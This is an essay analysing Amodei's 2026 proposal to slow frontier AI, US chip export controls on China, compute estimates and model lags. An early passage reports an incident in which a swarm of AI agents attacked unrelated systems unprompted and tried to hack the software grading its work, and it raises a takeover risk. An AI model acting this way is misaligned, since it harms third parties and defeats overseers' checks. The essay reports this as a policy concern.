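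Amodei (2026) begins *We Must Pace the Frontier* by arguing that a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares working on their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Two things changed his mind about slowing down. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thinks this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

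His other reason was an incident that summer involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the software that graded its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same flaws could take over the whole internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers.

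He wants developers to spend longer making each model safe, though he says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. They would use the time for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He expects researchers to learn a great deal from current models, which are capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

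His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
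3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent possible, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

In the argument, China limits how far companies can go before they reach the third step. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), Amodei writes that any slowdown in the democracies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. Otherwise, he says, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent and, if they survived them, could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

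Amodei therefore asks Washington to protect the lead by refusing to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment and by cracking down on smuggling and remote access, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He also wants action against unauthorised distillation and stronger security at AI companies.

He is much less definite about an eventual agreement with China. In a television interview after the essay appeared, he granted only that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, Shultz reports. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, describes the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the hotline the two governments had set up for reporting AI incidents, and he rejects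 a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In December he said a temporary halt might be worth considering if the other major powers joined, but he doubted it would last, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*. He preferred a mix of measures to slow AI worldwide, including chip controls.

### How much time a lead can buy

Amodei treats the American lead in AI as time that developers can use to slow down. If they are eight months ahead of Chinese developers, they can take eight months longer than they otherwise would without falling behind. Chip controls are supposed to lengthen that lead.

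He would like an extra year or two for alignment, but the American lead may not be that long without tighter chip controls. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months", and it thought that tighter controls and a curb on distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The time he wants is about as long as the lead his company hopes for, and much longer than the low end of its current estimate. This may be why an essay about slowing down contains so many requests about chips.

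For example, Amodei's second essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a forecasting model from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, but if they are roughly right, this one measure could use up much of a lead of several months.

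Lifland concludes that the United States' lead is far too short, because he thinks developers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe. If he is right, no plausible tightening of the controls would extend the lead enough, and a deal with China would be nearly necessary.

The United States may also have more room to slow down than its lead in months suggests. An American slowdown would also slow Chinese developers who distil American models, because they would have less to learn from. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's compute. As AI improves, compute increasingly provides speed and labour, because it runs more AI researchers, more parallel experiments and more AI workers across the economy. On this reasoning, a country with nine times its rival's compute could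 put two-thirds of it into safety and still have three times as much as its rival for everything else.

Parrack also considers how this might fail, for example if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. That worry seems serious, because if four American companies equally split a total nine times China's, each would have only a little over twice as much compute as a pooled Chinese project. Parrack further objects that the chip controls might fail during the slowdown, when Washington would need them most.

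### What Amodei wanted from a lead in January 2025

Amodei supported strict chip controls well before he proposed a slowdown, and for a different reason. In January 2025 DeepSeek had just released a model that came close to the best American ones at lower cost, and many people took this as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) replied that the controls now mattered even more. Cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips, he argued, because developers spend the savings on training smarter models.

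He expected AI that is better than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might then take the lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. Otherwise, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a time. Since AI can help to build better AI, even a temporary lead might become lasting. A year later, when Washington moved to allow H200 sales, he said the policy was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

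The 2025 essay proposed no slowdown and treated the lead as something to extend. By September 2026 the lead was also seen as time that could be used for safety. These aims conflict, because a company that takes six extra months over safety has, other things being equal, six months less of the advantage that Amodei once hoped to make permanent.

Amodei has not really given up the older aim. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". That could be true if China also slows down or if the American advantage in compute makes up for the delay, but not if the Americans simply use up their head start.

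### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic published its scenarios four months before the pacing essay. Both scenarios are set in 2028, by which time the company expects AI to be transforming economies and armies.

In the scenario it hopes for, Washington has closed the loopholes in the chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models lead China's by 12 to 24 months, and the gap is growing. When an American laboratory makes a leap in 2028, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for AI. American AI runs much of the world economy, and China sells its own to only a few autocracies.

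In the other scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. China's chip industry is still weak, but smuggled, rented and legally purchased American chips, along with distillation, keep its models only a few months behind America's. The government deploys these models across the economy and the armed forces faster than America does. Huawei and Alibaba build cheap data centres around the world, and Chinese hackers gain access to more foreign infrastructure.

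Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and thinks they go best when the American lead is large. It argues that when two countries are closely matched, companies on both sides feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also argues that a country that builds the most advanced systems responsibly has more influence over how others build theirs, and that a commanding lead would give Washington "significant leverage" to bring Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, trade and the wider rivalry.

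The point about pressure is the most persuasive, because it doesn't depend on a theory about Beijing. A company with a rival two months behind it has an obvious reason to skip a month of testing. The claim about leverage has less support. Anthropic cites evidence that Chinese developers do less on safety: only 3 of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of the year before, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, against 8% for American models. This is a good reason to care who is ahead, but it is not evidence that Chinese developers would become more careful if they fell further behind. A laboratory desperate for chips might well cut testing first.

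Nobody slows down in the scenario Anthropic hopes for, even though the paper describes conditions that would allow it. The lead is still growing, American laboratories are making great leaps, and the extra time is used to set norms.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells AI models in competition with Chinese developers, many of which offer theirs as free open-weight downloads. Anthropic faces weaker competition if Chinese companies lack chips or cannot distill American models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made this point about the September essay, according to Stan, and People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) makes it the main argument.

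American critics have raised the same concern. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead commercially and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf grants that the concern for safety may be genuine and objects mainly to letting the industry police itself.

This counts somewhat against the argument but does not settle the matter. Altman and Musk run competing companies and would have had reason to object if the plan served Anthropic alone. Their support is weaker evidence on the chip requests, because every American developer benefits when Chinese competitors are short of chips. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell to China, and nobody should take its view of the controls on trust either. The claims about compute depend on measurements that outsiders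 can check. The prediction that a large lead will make Beijing cooperative is harder to check, so readers have more reason to consider who is making it.

### Why the losing side might want a limit

The argument for a bargain is stronger than Anthropic's brief remarks on leverage suggest. If neither country accepts limits and China has far less compute, China can expect to finish second by a growing margin. It also shares the danger if American haste produces a catastrophe. Under a binding limit on both countries, China may still be second, but by a known margin and with some say in the rules. In the invented example from the previous section, suppose scarcity reduces what an unrestrained race is worth to Beijing from 4 to 2. The confidence Beijing needs in American restraint then falls from 67% to 50%. So the controls may make Beijing more willing to bargain by making the race less attractive,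 even though the damage they do to trust has the opposite effect.

The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 is a good precedent. Japan accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. Its government was proud and sensitive about its rank, and many Japanese officers hated the ratio. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted it because he judged that Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country, and that the gap would grow without a treaty.

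But the United States made concessions to get that treaty. It offered to scrap battleships it was already building and agreed not to strengthen its bases in the western Pacific. Japan could count the ships on both sides and see what it was getting. Amodei's plan offers Beijing much less, since American companies would slow down only as far as they could without losing the lead, and Washington would keep the chip controls. The naval treaty also did not last, since Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

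### Where the claims come apart

A real chip shortage may not interest Beijing in a bargain. If Chinese leaders believe self-reliance will end the shortage, they do better to wait than to sign. Anthropic answers that China invested heavily in its chip industry for years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. That is a reasonable basis for expecting the shortage to last, but a bargain depends on whether Chinese leaders expect it to. They must also care about the race to superintelligence. If China mainly wants to put ordinary AI to work across its economy, as Graylin and others maintain, coming second in that race is not much of a threat.

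Fear of losing can lead China to aggression as well as to refusing a bargain. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) shares Triolo's worry about Taiwan, because China might see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out. Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression. Both are possible, and the outcome probably depends on whether Beijing thinks it has been offered a tolerable second place.

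Liu Shengyu, a Chinese engineer at DeepSeek, reacted differently to the prospect of an American victory. In a widely shared post in September 2026, he wrote that AI would soon do his job as well as he could. He kept building it because other companies would continue anyway and because he did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, according to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu is not an official and speaks only for himself, but he saw the race as destructive and still treated a possible American win as a reason to continue.

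American companies may use their lead over China to race one another instead of working on safety, since each has rivals to fear whatever happens in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence as part of its strategy of setting a good example from the front. Amodei concedes that when his company leads, it pulls others towards better practice more strongly but also speeds up the field. The government could impose a slower pace on everyone, but President Trump had indicated that he was not interested, according to Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*.

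Amodei's answer is to bind the companies through legislation, which he proposed in November. It would require evaluators inside each company, who would make it harder to break a promise quietly, along with the waiting period and other limits on pace. Anthropic has also begun to slow itself a little by trying a shorter waiting period of 14 days and delaying one large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day waiting period, if the company kept it up, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the postponed run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These delays are small compared with a lead of months, though Anthropic's competitors in China and America had no obligation to match them.

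Using the lead for safety may also weaken the pressure on Beijing. If the United States uses its lead to make time for alignment work, the lead shrinks, and China has less reason to make concessions as it catches up. Keeping the lead intact as leverage gives the United States no extra time for safety while it waits for an agreement. Stan reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected to the essay on related grounds. Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation, yet he proposes to widen the American lead in the meantime.

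Defenders can reply that most of the plan survives a Chinese refusal, because the evaluators and the agreement among American companies do not need Beijing's consent. They can also argue that using some of the American lead to slow down is better than not slowing down at all. Leicht and Singer add that Beijing, which dismissed the essay as fearmongering, may change its position once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. That gives some hope for a bargain, but in their account Beijing would change its mind because of evidence of danger, which a chip shortage does not provide.

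Lifland would reverse the order. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown by both countries. He would have the United States resume development only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the competition allowed, while using other means to slow China down.

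## How short of compute China is and how far the shortage slows its frontier models

China is short of compute, as both views of the chip controls assume. Estimates of the shortage vary with what people count, but Chinese models are closer to American ones than any of those estimates would suggest.

### China's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, which gives the United States about seven times as much as China.

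This count goes by location, so a chip in a Malaysian data centre belongs to Malaysia's share even if a company in Beijing rents it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, instead tries to count all the compute that Chinese developers can use, including chips they reach over a network. It estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a 90% range from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. (One H100-equivalent is the arithmetic speed of one Nvidia H100.) A colleague of the writer estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for the work they do, and also got about 2.8 million. Neither writer saw the other's number until both had finished. But the second writer admits to a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk allows that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

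National totals also don't show how the chips are grouped, which matters because a large training run needs many chips working together. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world. This implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 40% of ChinaTalk's central estimate for all Chinese developers combined.

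### Where China's chips came from

Chinese companies made about a third of China's stock of AI chips, a researcher told Bloomberg Technology, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*. The researcher said that about another third came from abroad legally, either under licence or before the controls applied, and that smugglers brought in the rest.

The smuggled third of China's compute is the least certain part. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and investigative reporting, which account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then allows for undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The documented cases alone equal about a quarter of what China made or bought legally, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million. Smuggled chips could therefore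 make up from a fifth to more than half of China's compute.

Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Trade records point to Malaysia as one possible route. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was all spent on chips at $30,000 each, it bought a little over 100,000, so most of the smuggled chips must have taken other routes. Smuggling seems to have fallen since the middle of 2025. Smugglers may just have become better at hiding it, but EconoTimes notes that prices for controlled chips inside China have risen, as they would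 in a real shortage.

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If smuggled chips make up a third of these companies' stock, their share is about 8%, reasonably close to the 10% that Epoch AI gets by tracking where chips are located.

Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent out to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. If Grunewald is right, and smuggled chips are a third of the chips inside China, then rentals abroad add roughly another third to the domestic stock.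 That would reduce the American advantage from seven times to a little over five. This calculation combines two rough estimates, so it gives only an idea of the scale.

### What companies said in November 2026

Tencent and Alibaba reported quarterly results the week Washington extended the controls to remote access, and their executives were among the first in China to comment on the rule.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of Hunyuan, the company's main model, would now take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts, according to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026). TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026), a Chinese report of the same call, adds that Lau saw constraints on both the compute Tencent rents and the compute it builds. Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026) reports that he expected Chinese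 suppliers to catch up and that Tencent's heavy spending on compute will continue until 2028. Tencent is not short of money, since its capital spending had already risen 527% in a year, to 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion).

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said he saw no impact on the company's cloud business, because it mainly runs existing models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

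Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said almost the reverse. He expected the rule to affect the next year's products and services, and suggested cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more by 2028. But he said it was "too early at this stage" to know what would happen to Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. He also said chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already train very large models. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so investors have some reason to discount that remark.

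The evidence on Z.AI, a smaller developer, is weaker. EconoTimes says Z.AI has delayed its next model because of the new restrictions, but it does not quote the company and relies on reporting cited by a television programme.

These executives were forecasting the rule's effects rather than reporting them. The rule was only just taking effect when they spoke, and existing data centres had a grace period, so few developers can have lost many chips by then. An executive whose model is late also has an obvious motive to blame Washington, although one addressing shareholders has a motive to play the problem down.

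Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Bloomberg that specialised developers such as Z.AI and Moonshot would feel the most pressure. She thought DeepSeek might do better because it designs its software for efficiency and has already used Huawei chips for some of its training. She also expected the gap to widen over the next two years as American companies install stronger Nvidia chips. That is plausible, but it is her inference, and neither Tencent nor Alibaba said it.

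### How far behind Chinese models are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use the gap between open and closed models to measure China's lag. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) with benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He found Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on public release. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an earlier analysis of the same firm's index, put the recent lag at about 2 to 3.5 months, down from nearly ten months around December 2024.

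Other measures show a longer lag. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, and found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three months in their October 2025 study. In cybersecurity the lag is six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

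*How far behind are open models?* found a lag across 17 benchmarks of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private result is probably closer to the truth about general ability, though it is based on only eight benchmarks.

All these figures compare released models, so they understate the lag if American developers are keeping stronger ones to themselves. The chip shortage may also have forced only part of the lag, since American developers started earlier and earn far more, and Chinese developers might have trailed somewhat even with all the chips they wanted. If Chinese developers would not have been ahead without the shortage, it accounts for at most the whole lag of roughly three to ten months.

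### Converting compute into time

Given a sevenfold deficit, that is surprisingly little. Developers learn to do more with the same compute each year, so a country with fewer chips can reach any given capability by waiting. Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls g-fold a year. A developer with k times less compute than the leader will be able to match the leader's present model after t years, when g^t has grown to equal k. Taking logarithms,

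t = ln k / ln g

With k = 7 and g = 3, the wait is 1.95 / 1.10, or about 1.8 years.

The value of g is uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. Their range was 5 to 14 months, or a g between 1.8 and 5.3. Their data end in 2023, and progress may be faster now that AI does much of the research. Lau said Tencent's compute efficiency was rising quickly every year, but he gave no number. The table shows how much the choice of g matters. Its last row uses the 2026 gap between Huawei's output and Nvidia's, so it gives a rough idea of the wait if China had to depend on Huawei alone.

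| American advantage in compute | Wait if g = 2 | Wait if g = 3 | Wait if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 times (with rented chips) | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 7 times (chips inside each country) | 2.8 years | 1.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 25 times (Nvidia's output against Huawei's) | 4.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years |

Every entry is longer than the lag on any of the benchmarks. One reason is that the formula treats Chinese compute as fixed, when Chinese companies add chips while they wait. If their compute grows h-fold a year, the wait becomes

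t = ln k / (ln g + ln h)

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If Chinese compute grew at that rate too, the sevenfold deficit would delay China's models by about one year instead of 1.8. That is close to the eight to ten months on private benchmarks but still much longer than Raschka's three months.

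### Why the lag is shorter than the formula predicts

The sevenfold national gap in compute overstates the difference between one American project and one Chinese one, because American compute is spread over many uses. Epoch AI points out that the top developers do not use much of the world's AI compute. A Chinese company that devotes most of its chips to a single model can get closer to an American competitor than the national totals imply. But Epoch AI also expects these developers to take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would shrink this advantage.

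Renting chips abroad also helps Chinese developers. If renting reduces the American advantage from seven times to a little over five, the two formulas suggest that ending rentals completely would set Chinese developers back about two to three months. The delay could be longer for training, because the chips they rent abroad are the ones they cannot import, and those are the best for training.

The formula omits distillation, which draws on compute that somebody else paid for. Distillation may also explain part of the difference between scores on public and private tests, since a model can learn to answer familiar kinds of question from another model's answers without becoming as capable in general. Published research also saves compute, because once one laboratory has shown which method works, others can skip most of the failed experiments that led to it.

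Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. Distillation and published research both depend on someone else going first, so they can keep Chinese developers close behind the frontier but are much less useful for overtaking it.

### Running models, training them and experimenting

Mitchell's claim that Chinese chips are good enough to run models is technically credible. How fast a model writes its answer often depends on how quickly memory can deliver data to the processor, and Huawei does fairly well on this measure. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI finds that Huawei's Ascend 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000, offers the same memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300 at $40,000. The B300 is about 3.4 times better in arithmetic per dollar, which matters more for training.

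Chinese chipmakers have also become quick to support new models. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026) reports that more than ten of them had adapted their products to run SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B on the day it was released in November. However, the model is small, and the chipmakers were adapting their products to run it, not train it.

Alibaba's forecast of slower cloud growth shows that a company can still run short of compute when it serves many customers. Demand is lower in China than in the United States. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The Chinese companies' chips may meet more of their needs partly because they have fewer paying users, but it is hard to tell how much of their low revenue results from having too little compute to sell.

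Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI blames Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. The shortage could eventually help fix this, because Chinese laboratories that have to use Ascend find faults that Huawei can then repair. In his statement about Hunyuan, Lau likewise expected Chinese chips to take over more of the work of running models but admitted a delay in training.

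The shortage may do the most harm in research, where experiments compete for chips with training and with paying customers. This harm is the hardest for outsiders to see because no company reports how many experiments it abandons. Wu came closest when he said that, once T-Head's production has increased in 2027 or 2028, Alibaba will "be in a better position to control and pace the speed" at which it improves its models. His remark implies that chip supply sets that pace now.

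### When Chinese factories might end the shortage

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its latest does about half the arithmetic of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much compute. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the figure is only 6%. Feith cites a lower estimate of 1–2% of American production, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

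The main obstacle for now is high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of it abroad before Washington restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest use foreign memory from the stockpile or smugglers. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei would make only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than its total for 2026, while Nvidia could be making nearly a hundred million by then.

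More memory alone would not solve the problem. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028. Huawei would then be limited by its processors. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on a chip, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions until after 2030. Until then, SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. Huawei hopes to overcome this by stacking layers of circuits, but its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030.

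In an optimistic case where Chinese memory production expands hugely, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be a lot of compute by today's standards, but only 12–18% of what Nvidia may make in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations separately estimates that, even on aggressive assumptions, Huawei's output would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

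*Escape Velocity*, by the consultancy Futurum, is more hopeful about China. It expects the limits on AI chips to ease in 2027 or 2028 and those on the most advanced memory in 2028. Huawei's revenue from AI chips rose almost fourteenfold in nine quarters, according to the report, to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. But Huawei's revenue could grow this fast even as it fell further behind a competitor that started from a much higher base and kept improving its chips. TrendForce (2026) forecasts that domestic chips will take nearly 90% of China's high-end market this year, but they could do so while that market is still badly short of chips.

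For these reasons the shortage will probably worsen before it eases. If China's stock of compute grows by half each year, about what its own factories might supply, while America's grows 2.5-fold a year, the sevenfold gap would widen to nearly twentyfold after two years. The second formula would then give a lag of about two years, before allowing for distillation and the other shortcuts.

The two governments could also relieve the shortage much sooner. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if Washington let China have three million H200s in a year, China would gain more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia's outlook for the fourth quarter assumes no data-centre sales to China. Yet *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong in November. An H200 does arithmetic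 at the same speed as an H100, so by that measure the stockpile equals about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 H200s each, but Beijing had not approved imports on a large scale, so that part of the shortage is its own choice.

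## How China's chip policy responded when Washington tightened and loosened the controls

Washington has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since 2022, so Beijing's reactions offer a rough test of whether the controls drive it to race for superintelligence. If they do, China's push for its own chips should intensify after each tightening and relax after each loosening. But the controls have changed only a handful of times, mostly during a tariff dispute. Chip policy is also an indirect sign of Beijing's interest in racing, because a government can want its own chip industry without wanting to be first to superintelligence.

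### Self-reliance before October 2022

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted AI chips. In 2014 it set up a national chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan. In May 2015 the State Council published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that set a target for Chinese companies to supply 40% of the country's core components and key materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The five-year plans adopted in 2016 and 2021 both made technological self-reliance a national priority, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026).

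China's 2017 AI plan called for the country to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and lead the world by 2030, when its core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year.

American pressure began before 2022. In 2015 the Commerce Department stopped Intel from supplying processors to upgrade Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the world's fastest. A year later China unveiled a faster one built with Chinese processors. Engineers had been working on those processors for years, so the ban did not start the project, though it may have raised its priority.

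The measures against ZTE and Huawei had a wider effect. In April 2018 Washington barred American companies from supplying ZTE, which had broken the terms of a sanctions settlement, and within weeks ZTE had stopped most of its operations. President Trump let it resume business that summer after it paid a $1 billion fine. Washington put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and in 2020 it cut the company off from chips made abroad with American technology. China's Big Fund raised a second round of about 204 billion yuan in October 2019. But Huawei had announced its Ascend AI chips in October 2018, before it was blacklisted.

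China's chip goals, much of the funding and its main AI chip all came before the controls of October 2022. But the policy had not yet succeeded. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made only about 16% of the chips the country used in 2020. Chinese AI developers mostly bought from Nvidia, because its chips were better and nothing stopped them. The controls could therefore still change a lot about how companies behaved, even if Beijing's goals were already set.

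### Retaliation from 2022 to 2025

Beijing's trade responses became faster and more costly to the United States, as the table shows.

| American step | Chinese trade response | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022: first AI chip controls | Complaint to the World Trade Organization | 9 weeks |
| 17 October 2023: ban on the A800 and H800 | Export licences for graphite | 3 days |
| 2 December 2024: controls on memory and more chipmaking machines | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 1 day |
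| 29 September 2025: controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Sweeping export controls on rare earths | 10 days |

Between these dates, Beijing also barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying chips from Micron, an American memory maker, in May 2023. That July, days after the Netherlands announced limits on sales of chipmaking machines, Beijing announced that exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, would need licences from August. Ministries can hardly draft an export ban overnight, so Beijing probably had the December 2024 measure ready and was waiting for an occasion to use it.

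China's spending on chip self-reliance is harder to connect to American decisions. The Big Fund's third round, in May 2024, raised 344 billion yuan. The second round had been 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. The bigger increase after the AI chip controls is consistent with the controls having sped up the spending. But the rounds came about five years apart, which looks more like a planning cycle than a series of reactions.

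### The H20 in 2025

The April 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20 chip provides almost no evidence of how Beijing responds to tighter controls. Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements that month, but it did so in response to Trump's new tariffs, several days before the H20 restriction.

The July reversal is more informative because Washington was again offering chips that Chinese companies had been buying until April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), his remark so angered Chinese officials that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20 and to use Chinese chips or older hardware instead. The essay links their anger to the nineteenth-century opium trade.

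The insult may explain the timing, but it does little to explain why the policy continued into the next year and covered a different chip. Regulators also had other complaints, and at the end of July they summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, which the company denied.

Phenomenal World adds that China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips a few weeks later. Press reports at the time described a narrower order for large companies to stop buying one model, the RTX Pro 6000D. If the ban was ever total, it did not last, and by October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a similar, less powerful Nvidia card that complies with US export controls.

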